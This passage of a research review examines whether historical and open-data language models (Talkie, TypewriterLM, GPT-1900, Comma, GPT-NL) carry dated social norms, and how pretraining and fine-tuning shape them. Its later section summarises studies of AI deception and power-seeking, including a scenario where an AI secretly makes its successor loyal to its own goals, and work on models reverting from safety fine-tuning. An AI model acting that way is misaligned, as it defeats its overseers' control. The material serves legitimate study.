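Luo and colleagues tested several historical models on 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. By the looser of two standards, the fine-tuned version of Talkie showed real knowledge of 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, and a fine-tuned TypewriterLM of 0.6%. But the two models showed knowledge of only 53.3% and 20.3%, respectively, of the events before their cutoffs. A model that forgets most of its training text will also forget most of any later text that leaked into it, so the test can miss much of the leakage.

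Some leaks of later text into the training data can be traced to a probable source. TypewriterLM's training text should stop at 1913, but the model correctly gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic. The probable source is a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that the library catalogue dates by its first issue, in 1882. An earlier version of the model produced information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789. Talkie's filtering has similar gaps, and its output includes some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

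The passage from the House journal credits Martin Luther King and the civil rights movement with the Act, so it could have taught the model a modern view of segregation as well as a date. The date reveals the leak because nobody could have known it in 1913, but the view is much harder to recognise as modern, since some people opposed segregation long before then.

The same goes for women's rights. If TypewriterLM said that a wife's property should be her own, the answer could come from Mill's 1869 book or from a modern introduction to it. Luo and colleagues note that finding leaked social values requires drawing out particular answers and judging them. The judge would have to decide how unusual an opinion was in 1913, which is harder than deciding whether a passage is prejudiced, a question on which Kocur's five judges could not agree.

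Filters have the same weakness. The Wieszcz-XIX filter searches for modern words and late dates, and Talkie's searches for telltale short sequences of words. An essay on marriage from 1935 might contain none of these, so both filters could miss it.

Measuring how poorly a model predicts text doesn't solve the problem. Kocur compared how well Wieszcz-XIX predicts words from its own period and words from after 1918, using the training loss function, measured in bits per byte of text. The largest version's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on the later words, while two modern Polish models showed no such gap. This is good evidence that Wieszcz-XIX hasn't learned the later words.

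However, the method depends on unfamiliar vocabulary. "NKWD", the Polish abbreviation for Stalin's secret police, scored 8.17 bits per byte, but the Polish for "Second World War" scored only 0.73, because each of its words was ordinary in 1900. The method could miss a sentence saying that wives and husbands should share the housework for the same reason.

A more reliable test would be to remove the suspect documents, retrain the model and see whether its moral answers change. This would be expensive for Talkie, but the largest version of Wieszcz-XIX cost only about $67 to train. Researchers could afford to retrain it several times, which they would need to do to separate the effect of the documents from chance differences between training runs.

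## The norms of general-purpose models trained on open data

Few people would pick a historical model as an everyday assistant, because it knows almost nothing of the past century. They are more likely to use a mixed open model, which is a general-purpose model pretrained on a copyright-safe corpus of old and recent text. Four projects have built models of roughly this kind, although KL3M's corpus contains hardly any old books and GPT-NL also trained on newspapers under special licences:

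| Model | Parameters | Training text | Published ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1 | 7 billion | 1 or 2 trillion tokens from the Common Pile | Nine of knowledge and reasoning, two of coding |
| Pleias | 350 million and 1.2 billion | About 1 and 5 trillion tokens from Common Corpus, with repeats | Three multilingual tests |
| KL3M | 1.7 billion | US legal documents | Perplexity on three kinds of text |
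| GPT-NL | 26 billion | 1.9 trillion tokens of Dutch, English, code and other languages | EuroEval, a set of Dutch and English tests |

The builders' main results for these models include no scores for bias, toxicity or values.

### What the builders tested

Kandpal and colleagues trained two versions of Comma. The version trained on one trillion tokens beat older models of the same size and training length, such as Llama 1, on more than half of the 11 tests. SIQA, the test most closely related to norms, has multiple-choice questions about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. The version trained on two trillion tokens did especially well on it. But a model that correctly predicts how a husband will react when his wife takes a job may still say that she should have stayed at home.

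Before training, the team removed toxic text with two classifiers trained on the Jigsaw dataset of online comments. Classifiers trained on such comments are poorly suited to detecting the polite prejudice in a Victorian sermon, so this filter probably did little to remove dated norms. The Common Pile page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists the two base models and their training data but no fine-tuned version, so anyone who wants an assistant has to fine-tune Comma first.

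Langlais and colleagues tested the Pleias models on three benchmarks in which a model chooses between two options, so guessing would score about 50%. The table includes Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size, for comparison:

| Benchmark | What the model picks | Pleias 350M | Pleias 1.2B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBLiMP | The grammatical sentence | 77.4% | 79.7% | 79.9% |
| XStoryCloze | The sensible end of a story | 50.9% | 52.6% | 59.4% |
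| XCOPA | The likely cause or effect | 53.3% | 54.1% | 59.3% |

The Pleias models are good at grammar but pick the correct ending or cause only slightly more often than chance. They might therefore answer a two-choice test of values nearly at random, which would be easy to mistake for balanced views.

Langlais and colleagues recommend the old books and newspapers for teaching models creative writing. They cite an analysis of a million ChatGPT conversations in which over 30% of requests were for things like stories, role-play and poetry. Dated norms are also easiest to miss in fiction, but none of the three benchmarks includes a story-writing task.

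The ALEA Institute's model card, *kl3m-003-1.7b Model*, reports only perplexity scores for KL3M. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average training penalty per token, so a perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. KL3M scored 2.00 on legal text, 9.61 on news and 18.25 on Wikipedia. The institute also claims "Empirically lower toxicity and bias", but gives no score and names no model for comparison. The toxicity claim could well be true, because the model continues even the words "Under this" in the style of a statute, and statutes rarely contain insults. However, older statutes could bar a married woman from signing a contract.

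GPT-NL's builders, led by the Dutch research organisation TNO, want it mainly to summarise and simplify documents that users supply, and to answer questions from them. In *Training Pipeline* (2025), de Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues report that the base model scored 90% on judging the sentiment of Dutch book reviews, 67% on summarising English and 61% on summarising Dutch. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it scored 3% in English and −2% in Dutch; random guessing scores about 0 in either language.

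TNO was still developing Dutch benchmarks for bias when that document appeared in December 2025. The team also had a language model rate the harmlessness of the fine-tuned versions' answers from 1 to 5, but it didn't report those scores in its discussion of the results. The test prompts came from the same sources as the fine-tuning data, and most were probably ordinary tasks, such as summaries, that seldom involve questions about how people should live.

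Organisations have been trying out GPT-NL since February 2026. TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) describes a trial in Gem, a chatbot that nearly thirty Dutch municipalities use every day. A trial at the Dutch national library may be more informative about old text. The library is using copyright-free newspapers, books and magazines, partly to learn what kind of answers the model gives, according to CENL's *KB becomes launching partner of GPT-NL*.

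### Whether curated text is more modern

GPT-NL's builders, Van Oort and colleagues, write that web text may be rich in "discriminatory, offensive or outdated opinions" unless thoroughly filtered. They hope that a corpus of mostly curated and moderated sources will contain less bias and offensive content, and they expect this to make the model less prejudiced.

This is convincing for abuse, because council clerks, judges and newspaper editors keep most insults out of what they publish. But an editor in 1880 had no reason to remove an opinion that most readers shared, and a library that scans the newspaper today will keep it too. Curation reduces outdated opinions only if it favours recent sources or critics of the old norms. In the public part of the GPT-NL corpus, the sources are mostly recent for Dutch but not for English:

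| Language | Total tokens (billions) | Old books, newspapers and archives (billions) | Old share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 36.4 | 4.1 | 11% |
| English | 207.1 | 157.1 | 76% |
| German and others | 48 | 31 | 65% |

Municipal council documents are the largest Dutch source, at 14.1 billion tokens. The team needed much more English and German text than it could otherwise find, so it took large public-domain collections from Common Corpus. It also added 17.6 billion tokens from the newspaper collection *American Stories*, whose builders advise against this use.

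Van Oort and colleagues acknowledge that the Dutch archives contain a lot of harmful content, and say they kept the archives for their historical context. The works are at least 100 years old and include records of the Dutch East India Company. But the corpus has about 38 times as much old text in English as in Dutch, so the archives are a small part of the problem.

The team expected to limit the harm by repeating risky datasets less often than safe ones, but the mixing figures from de Oliveira Filho and colleagues show no sign of this for English. They sorted the text by language and by quality, judged by factors such as the source's reputation, its recency and the number of scanning errors. They repeated both low- and high-quality English 1.37 times in the first of three main passes and 1.32 times in the other two.

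The lower-quality English group has 158 billion tokens, almost exactly the size of the three old English collections combined, so it must consist almost entirely of them. It supplied 38% of the tokens in the first pass and 39% in the other two. Adding the German public-domain text brings the old share of the main passes to about 45%. Old books make up only about 2% of Comma's training tokens.

De Oliveira Filho and colleagues write that the final stage of training used only high-quality sources, although their table repeats the earlier mix. The training results support the written description, because the model kept getting better at predicting high-quality text and got worse at predicting the rest. If the description is right, the English training ended mostly on research papers, which could weaken dated norms. But the model might have become worse at predicting old books simply because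 it no longer expected scanning errors.

Comparing GPT-NL's answers in its two main languages, English and Dutch, would be a simple way to test whether old training text makes a model's norms older. After the first pass, the team added modern Dutch text, much of it from newspaper publishers, which lowered the old share of the Dutch text to about 7%. If old text has this effect, the base model should give more dated answers in English than in Dutch. The result would only be suggestive, because the sources also differ in subject matter and some of what a model learns in one language carries over to another.

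### What standard bias tests measure

Builders of other models do publish bias tests. *LLaMA* (2023), which introduced Llama 1, includes bias and toxicity tests, with a warning that they are "not sufficient to fully understand the risks". Anyone could run the same tests on Comma, but a good result would be only weak evidence that the model lacks dated norms.

One common test, CrowS-Pairs, consists of pairs of sentences that differ mainly in which group they mention. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotypical sentence a higher probability, so an unbiased model should score 50%. A model that could not process the meaning of either sentence would also score about 50%, which is a concern with models as weak as the two from Pleias.

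Another test, BBQ, consists of questions about short scenes. For example, a man and a woman come out of a maths exam, and the question is who found it difficult. If the scene gives no clue, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and the test measures how often the model names the person who fits the stereotype.

Both tests date from the early 2020s and use modern English to cover stereotypes common in the United States at the time. They may miss prejudices that were common in old newspapers but have since faded. A model that distinguishes old text from modern text will also give the old text little weight when it answers questions in modern English, so it could pass both tests and still give dated answers to questions that sound old.

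A more basic problem is that these tests mostly measure assumptions about what people are like, but dated norms are often about how people should live. A model could correctly say that nobody can tell who found the exam difficult, then advise the woman to leave university when she marries.

Toxicity tests have a similar gap. In RealToxicityPrompts, a model completes about 100,000 prompts, and an outside service scores the completions for toxicity. Bradley's remarks about women's delicacy would probably get a low toxicity score. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that a model trained on filtered web text did about as well as Llama and Mistral on this test and showed similar biases on BBQ. These models all learned mainly from recent web text, so their similar scores are little evidence of how a model would behave if three quarters of its English training text were old.

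A better test would include questions about the same norm in the language of each period, such as "Should my girlfriend keep her job after we get married?" and "Ought a young lady to retain her situation upon her marriage?"

### A comparison that would isolate the effect

Even with such a test, comparing Comma with Llama 1 would not isolate the effect of old text. Comma's corpus has many patents and few personal blogs, and its builders used their own tokenizer and filters. Llama 1's training data also contained old text, in books from Project Gutenberg. If Comma gave more dated advice about marriage than Llama 1, the cause could be its old books or its lack of recent writing on the subject. If it didn't, 2% might be too little old text to have a visible effect.

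A controlled experiment would train several models with the same design, tokenizer and number of tokens, and vary only the share of period text, for example 0%, 2%, 10% and 45%. The modern replacement text would have to cover the same subjects as the old books, or researchers could not separate the effect of age from that of subject matter. Recent novels and newspapers would be ideal, but most are under copyright, so the model without old text could not be copyright-safe.

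Each model would answer the same questions in modern and period wording, before and after identical fine-tuning. The results would help to separate several explanations:

| Which answers become more dated as the old share rises | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only those to period wording | The model keeps the eras apart |
| Those to both wordings, but only before fine-tuning | The model blends the eras, and fine-tuning removes or hides the effect |
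| Those to both wordings, before and after fine-tuning | Old text affects the advice that ordinary users get |
| None | Old text has little effect, or the test is too weak to detect it |

Detecting a small effect requires many answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in dated answers from 5% to 8%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,050 answers from each model, spread over many questions. They would also have to train each model several times from different random starting points to see how much the results vary by chance.

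Kandpal and colleagues have already run a similar experiment that measured ability. They trained seven 1.7-billion-parameter models of identical design on 28 billion tokens each, using a different dataset for each model. The model trained on FineWeb, a filtered web crawl, scored best on most tests. The Common Pile model beat those trained on Common Corpus, KL3M and another openly licensed corpus on every test. Testing these models' norms would be a good start, because Common Corpus has far more old text than the Common Pile or KL3M. But the datasets also differ in language and subject matter, so a difference in norms could have other causes.

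The full experiment would not take much computing time. Judging by the figures Pleias reported, training one model of this size would take between 180 and 400 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Testing four shares of old text, with three training runs each, would take at most 4,800 hours, about a fifth of what Pleias used for its 1.2-billion-parameter model.

Talkie and its modern twin are already close to the two extremes in their share of old text. Researchers would still have to train models with shares in between, because the effect may not grow steadily as the share rises. More old text also creates stronger training pressure for a model to distinguish the eras.

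## Fine-tuning models built on historical text

Such an experiment needs identical fine-tuning because fine-tuning brings in text and preferences of its own. In a historical model, it can also bring in the present. Nobody in 1913 wrote sample conversations with a chatbot, so builders who want an assistant must either adapt old books or get help from modern people and models. Three teams did this in different ways:

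| Model | Where the example answers came from | What modern models did |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie | Old reference books, then Talkie itself | Rated Talkie's answers and held conversations with it |
| TypewriterLM | Words from passages written before 1913 | Wrote questions, and ranked or filtered the examples |
| GPT-1900 | Modern models | Wrote the answers |

Comparing these models provides a natural experiment in how modern influence enters them, but only a rough one, because they also differ in cutoff date and size. GPT-1900 is the smallest, with 3.29 billion parameters.

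### Manner and norms

Fine-tuning can change a model's vocabulary, tone, response length and layout. It can make the model better at following instructions, such as a request for two sentences. It can also change which norms the model endorses, though not necessarily along with the other changes.

Tests of style and obedience don't show whether a model's norms are dated, as two invented answers illustrate. "It is in no wise unbecoming in a wife to follow a profession" is written in the style of 1880 but expresses a norm that most people now accept. A bulleted list headed "5 reasons to quit your job after the wedding" is modern in style but expresses a dated norm. A test of style would classify the first answer as old and the second as new, and both answers could pass a test of obedience. The published before-and-after tests of these three models measure style, obedience and knowledge.

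### Talkie's manuals and its modern judge

Levine and colleagues turned old books with a regular structure into questions and answers for fine-tuning Talkie. They used cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias, collections of poems and fables, and manuals on etiquette and letter writing, including *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859). They avoided ready-made sets of questions and answers because these would have taught Talkie modern facts, a modern style and modern ideas of how a chatbot behaves.

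A dictionary entry mostly teaches a model the form of an answer, while an etiquette manual also teaches a norm, because its subject is how men and women should behave. In pretraining, the model sees such a rule inside a book full of other signs of its age, but in a fine-tuning example the same rule appears in the assistant's own voice as the answer to an undated question. The model may have learned in pretraining that people gave this advice in 1859, but the fine-tuning example trains it to give the advice.

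Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) quotes Talkie's advice for a man calling on a lady. He should send up his card, leave if she doesn't come down, and call no more than "once a fortnight, in the winter, and once a month, in the summer". The advice is harmless, but Talkie presents it as current, without mentioning a period. It might have answered the same way without the manuals, since its pretraining text was also full of such rules.

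Fine-tuning on conduct manuals could make a model stricter than people of the period were. The manuals record how their authors wanted people to behave, and an author has little reason to print a rule that everybody already follows.

The team then used a program to generate prompts asking for things like summaries, information and longer conversations. Talkie answered them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers. The team used these judgements to train Talkie with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. On prompts kept out of training, the judge's average rating of how well Talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Some of that rise may reflect Claude's preferences, since its judgements were also used in training. Finally, the team had Claude Opus 4.6 chat with Talkie, selected the better conversations and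 fine-tuned Talkie on those.

Levine and colleagues admit that feedback from an AI "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". After preference training, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in listicles, the list-format articles common on websites. The team hopes to use its own historical base models as judges in future. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the problem also has a legal side, because the base model was trained only on out-of-copyright text but the chat version depends on modern models that were not.

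### How a judge can weaken a norm by accident

Nobody asked Claude to reward lists. Its ratings evidently favoured them anyway, and the same thing could happen with opinions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Talkie gives a dated answer to a question about working wives 80% of the time. The judge has to pick whichever of two answers follows the instruction better. When one is dated and the other isn't, it picks the dated one only 40% of the time, perhaps because that answer seems less helpful to the woman who asked. Direct preference optimisation has a setting, β, that limits how far the model can move from its starting point. If training continued to its theoretical optimum, the result would be

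new odds = old odds × (0.4 / 0.6)^(1/β)

Before fine-tuning, the odds of the dated answer are 4 to 1. With β at 0.5, they fall to 1.8 to 1, so the model gives the dated answer 64% of the time. With β at 0.1, it gives that answer only 6.5% of the time. Real training usually stops before the optimum, so the actual change could be much smaller. But a slight, consistent preference in the judge could remove most of a norm without anyone intending it.

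This route has limits. The judge can only choose between Talkie's answers, so it can't promote a view that never appears in them. If most of the team's prompts asked for summaries and information, few can have been about marriage or race, and any effect on those subjects would have to carry over from others. A judge might also favour a dated opinion for seeming to suit a model from 1930. And if the Time Machine Experiment used the fine-tuned version, Talkie still expressed disapproval of interracial marriage after this training.

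### What changed in Talkie

Two benchmarks tested Talkie both before and after fine-tuning. The top three rows come from Underwood and colleagues, who score from 0 to 100, and the other two from Luo and colleagues:

| Measure | Base | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a passage to fit a given setting | 12.6 | 32.9 |
| Matching the style of the requested date | 54.4 | 87.7 |
| Resembling authentic historical prose rather than a model's | 32.6 | 32.1 |
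| Events before the cutoff recalled, with the right year | 2.9% | 34.5% |
| Events after the cutoff recalled, by a looser standard | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Training with a modern judge made Talkie better at writing in the style of a requested date, probably because it got better at following instructions. The prompts name a date, and a base model often fails to follow such instructions. The listicles therefore don't show that a modern judge makes everything about a model more modern.

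The results differ when researchers measure the probabilities Talkie assigns to answers they supply. The fine-tuned version chose the authentic wording for a missing phrase or sentence 37.4% of the time, compared with 39.5% for the base model, and for a whole passage 23.8% of the time, compared with 24.9%. Its ability to identify a period's wording hardly changed, although its accuracy on knowledge and inference questions fell from 44.0% to 25.1%. Dated norms may have survived fine-tuning as well as the wording did, but these scores can't establish that.

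The jump in recalled events complicates any test of norms. Talkie's base model presumably already contained information about many of these events, and fine-tuning taught it to answer questions about them, though the encyclopedia examples may have added a few events. Fine-tuning could bring out opinions in the same way. A base model that responds to a question about wives with three more questions expresses no norm, so its fine-tuned version could look more prejudiced merely because it answers.

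Fine-tuning can also change a model's style at the expense of other abilities. When Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a modern OpenAI model, on period text, its score for resembling authentic prose rose from 11.9 to 88.4. But its score for filling gaps in passages fell from 65.6 to 38.9, so a large change in style is a poor guide to what else has changed.

### TypewriterLM's restriction to old words

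Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern language out of the answers altogether. They accept an example answer y, based on a source passage p, only if

every word of y is in V(p) ∪ A

V(p) is the set of words in the passage, and A is a short list of grammatical words such as "the", "thou" and common conjunctions. Any number in the answer must also appear in the passage. A program allows for some changes in word endings and for scanning errors, such as a word split across two pages, then discards every answer that still breaks the rule.

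The team made two sets of examples this way. The smaller has 1,000 single questions and answers. Claude Opus wrote the questions, and people checked the results for modern knowledge. A version with 1,030 examples adds 30 dialogues, half from parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864, with the answers copied word for word, and half from catechisms and writers such as Lucian and Dickens. For the larger set, the team fine-tuned TypewriterLM to write questions for existing answers, which produced 287,860 examples after filtering.

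The rule controls vocabulary, but an answer can change a norm without new words. If a passage reads "A wife should not seek employment away from home", an answer that drops "not" satisfies the rule and reverses the advice. Most accepted answers presumably keep the sense of their source, however. If so, the rule preserves dated norms along with dated words, especially when the source is a catechism, which teaches duties as correct answers to set questions.

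Modern preferences can still enter through selection, even when all the text is old. A language model ranked the candidates for the smaller set by quality and by how well each answer stood on its own. If it gave low ranks to answers about a wife's obedience, few of them would reach the final 1,000. A language model also filtered the larger set by checking whether questions and answers made sense together.

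Luo and colleagues compared two versions of TypewriterLM, one trained on the smaller set and one on the larger, with GPT-1900 on 376 general prompts that a historical model could plausibly answer. GPT-4o-mini, a small modern model, chose the better answer in each pair. It preferred the small-set version to GPT-1900 46.5% of the time and the large-set version 42.0% of the time. With that many prompts, 46.5% is compatible with a tie, but 42.0% probably isn't. On a separate test of instructions that a program can check, neither version differed significantly from GPT-1900. Talkie did significantly better than the small-set version on all four measures in that test, and better than the large-set version on one.

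Even with the restriction, TypewriterLM learned to follow instructions to some extent. It is harder to judge how much the restriction hurt performance, because TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900 and might have been expected to beat it. The modern judge may also have favored GPT-1900's answers because their style was more modern.

The team kept the first set small partly to limit how far the model drifted from its historical language, but trained on it 15 times, compared with once for the larger set. On descriptions of events before 1913, the average loss was 1.235 bits per byte for the base model, 1.958 for the small-set version and 1.227 for the large-set version. The descriptions are in modern English from Wikipedia, so the small-set version's higher loss doesn't prove that it lost its period style. But it suggests that training repeatedly on a thousand old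 examples can change a model more than training once on a few hundred thousand.

### GPT-1900's modern ghostwriters

Luo and colleagues report that modern models freely wrote the example answers for GPT-1900. The model's card, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3*, describes it as answering "as a thoughtful 19th-century mind would". Having modern models write the answers is the most direct way for modern norms to enter a historical model. Talkie's judge could only choose among Talkie's own outputs, but a modern model writing the answers can put any opinion into Victorian prose, including one that hardly appears in the pretraining text. It could also exaggerate the period's prejudices, since modern models tend to caricature the past.

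Another version, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, was fine-tuned on 32,489 conversations after its developer removed "strong opinions, political positions, and period-inappropriate moral judgments", according to its card. The aim was a model that would discuss physics without editorialising. The filtering suggests that the ghostwriters had included moral judgments that didn't suit the period, presumably modern ones. The card doesn't give the number of such judgments or report any test of the model's own.

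Removing opinions from the fine-tuning examples also does not change what the base model learned from 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. If someone asks the "safe" version whether a wife should work, it has no example to follow and may fall back on what it learned from that text, giving Victorian advice about marriage even if it is a safe starting point for physics.

### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published answers to the same moral questions from both the base and fine-tuned versions of any of these three models. Without that direct test of whether fine-tuning changed their norms, the arguments about manuals and judges remain predictions.

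Yakura and colleagues came close to running such a test, though for a different purpose. They used Talkie's base model to score how compatible various moral answers were with historical text, based on the average training penalty per token. Their published averages imply a penalty of about 2.5 for the answers they had collected from Talkie and about 4.0 for those from GPT-5.5, which correspond to typical probabilities of 9% and 2% per token. The base model therefore predicted Talkie's answers much better, but the scores reflect wording as well as opinion, so GPT-5.5's modern phrasing would raise the penalty even if the two models agreed.

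A better measure would hold the wording fixed. Researchers could take one of the study's unfinished sentences, such as the one about a married woman taking a paying job, and compute

D = ln P("right" | sentence) − ln P("wrong" | sentence)

for both versions. A positive D means that the model leans towards approval. Because the two endings are equally plain words, differences in style would mostly cancel out, and the base model wouldn't need to know how to hold a conversation. Researchers would have to repeat the test with other pairs of words and other phrasings, since Talkie's verdicts can depend on small details. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) has already compared base and fine-tuned versions of modern models for how they represent moral concepts.

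The official download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers both models needed for this test, the base model and the fine-tuned version. It doesn't list the version that existed after training on the manuals but before Claude judged any answers. That version matters because the manuals may have made Talkie's norms more dated and the judge may have made them less so. If the two effects were about equal, the public versions would give the same verdicts, and fine-tuning would seem to have had no effect.

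## How far fine-tuning removes what pretraining taught

No one has published such a comparison for a historical model, so the best evidence comes from similar experiments on modern ones. Some teams pretrained models on different text, fine-tuned them identically and looked for differences that remained. Others tested one model at every stage from base version to finished assistant. Almost all of these models learned from recent text, so the results may not hold for models trained on older text such as Victorian sermons.

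### Differences that survive identical fine-tuning

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on how the age of pretraining text affects models after fine-tuning. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one property of the data at a time. To vary the text's age, they rebuilt the web corpus C4 from crawls of different years. They then fine-tuned every model on the same examples for each test, so any consistent difference in scores had to come from pretraining. Models did worse when the test data was older or newer than their pretraining text. Substantial fine-tuning didn't make up for this, and the drop was greater for larger models.

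The tests measured accuracy, not opinions, and the crawls were years apart rather than a century. A longer gap might be harder to overcome. But these models had no text from after their crawls, whereas a mixed open model has plenty of recent text for fine-tuning to build on.

In their 2023 study, Longpre and colleagues also removed text that Perspective, a service for rating online comments, scored as toxic. The resulting models wrote less toxic text but generalised less well to new tasks. Books and web pages improved the models most and contributed most to toxic output. Later experiments, such as the rewriting and tagging in *Safety Pretraining*, suggest that developers can avoid much of this trade-off between safety and ability by changing how harmful text appears instead of deleting it.

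*Alignment Pretraining* tested conduct instead of accuracy, although the conduct was that of AI systems. Its researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text without most discussions of AI. The other two had the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly or well. Each model then had to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor could secretly make it loyal to its own goals. The base models chose the bad action at these rates:

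| Pretraining text | Questions that the synthetic documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same fine-tuning on about 4 billion tokens, made up of 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The effect of a difference in 1% of the pretraining text persisted. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time on the covered questions, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with the well-behaved examples.

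The synthetic documents were far more concentrated than any library, which limits the comparison with the old books that supply about 2% of Comma's training tokens. For each covered question, the team generated about 2,800 documents showing an AI make the right choice in a similar situation. The documents also described AI systems, and the test told the model that it was one, whereas old texts such as sermons on wifely duty don't describe AI at all.

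After fine-tuning, the model trained with examples of bad behavior chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary text, so the lasting effect came from the good examples. The team trained only one model per condition, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but nothing in these results suggests that the effect of a few extra bad examples must survive fine-tuning.

The safety examples in the fine-tuning data dealt mainly with toxic or dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and the pursuit of power. The researchers blame this mismatch for the best model getting slightly worse during fine-tuning. The mismatch is perhaps the closest parallel with dated norms, because the usual safety examples wouldn't cover advice that a wife should give up her job either.

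### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Another way to separate the two stages is to give different base models each other's fine-tuning data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*) did this with OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model on each of the two models' instruction datasets, with three random seeds per pairing, which produced 12 models. They then scored the models for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model how much to allocate for some purpose, either with no figure in the prompt or after asking whether it meant to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the normalised difference between the two sets of answers.

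The models' scores grouped more by pretraining than by fine-tuning data. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and rises as groups become more distinct, was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by fine-tuning data, and 0.014 on average for random groups.

A score of 0.104 is still low, so the models within a group differed a good deal. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, and the experiment can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training text. To save money, the team used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone. This might favour whatever the models learned in pretraining. However, versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned in full showed the same pattern.

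Some of these biases barely showed before fine-tuning. On a test of whether a conclusion's believability affects judgements of a valid argument, the base versions of T5 and OLMo scored −0.03 and 0.04, while their original fine-tuned versions scored 0.50 and −0.32. Most of the models fine-tuned on swapped data kept the direction of bias associated with their base model. Pretraining had apparently left a tendency that appeared only once the models learned to follow instructions.

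If dated norms behave like this, a clean result on a base model does not guarantee a clean result on the assistant built from it. But most of the 32 biases have little to do with how people should live. Stereotyping and in-group favouritism are exceptions, though Itzhak and colleagues draw their conclusion from all the scores together.

### Slipping back

Fine-tuning can also wear off. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models have a kind of elasticity: after fine-tuning, a little further training tends to return them to their pretrained behaviour. Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses all its training data at once. If a small new dataset disturbs the model, then for each older dataset

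size of dataset × change in the model's fit to it ≈ constant

The fit therefore changes least for the largest dataset. With the 550 billion tokens of pretraining and 4 billion of fine-tuning in *Alignment Pretraining*, the disturbance would affect the fine-tuned behaviour almost 140 times as much as the pretrained behaviour. That figure is only illustrative, because the derivation assumes that the data follows a particular mathematical distribution and that the model learns from all the datasets at once, whereas developers train on them in sequence.

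Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples started out better but deteriorated faster during the second round, before the decline levelled off. The effect was stronger in larger versions of Qwen and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

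They also compared the training loss for moving a model forward, towards a later stage of fine-tuning, with the loss for moving it back. Moving back had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although in the closest one the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. Loss also depends on how predictable the example answers are, so it is an imperfect measure of how hard a change is.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this work and finds that the examples most likely to set off a return to pretrained behavior are those that differ most from what the aligned model would have written. A museum that fine-tuned a modern assistant on its Victorian letters would be using such examples, without any wish to change the assistant's opinions. People can do this to any model they can download, and no developer can test for every later use.

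A mixed open model that reverts, however, would answer a prompt as its base version did, and that answer needn't reflect older norms. If pretraining had taught the model to tell the eras apart, a question in modern English would still get a mostly modern answer. A historical model was pretrained only on period text, so any modern opinions it picked up in fine-tuning should be more fragile.

### How quickly stated opinions change

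Fine-tuning does, however, change the answers models give to direct questions about values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked such answers through the fine-tuning of four models, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen 3. They used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o rated how far each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these ratings and agreed with 92%.

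The first stage, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, changed the models' positions quickly. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and this probability came close to its peak in the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

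Much of the difference comes from the two datasets. Of their examples on related topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them opinions, but the models also picked up the opinions in the examples.

A neutral answer isn't necessarily an improvement. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote many of the dataset's replies and often declined to take sides. A model that answers "Should a wife obey her husband?" with a survey of opinions has stopped endorsing the dated norm, but it treats a settled question as open and may give the same opinion as before if pressed.

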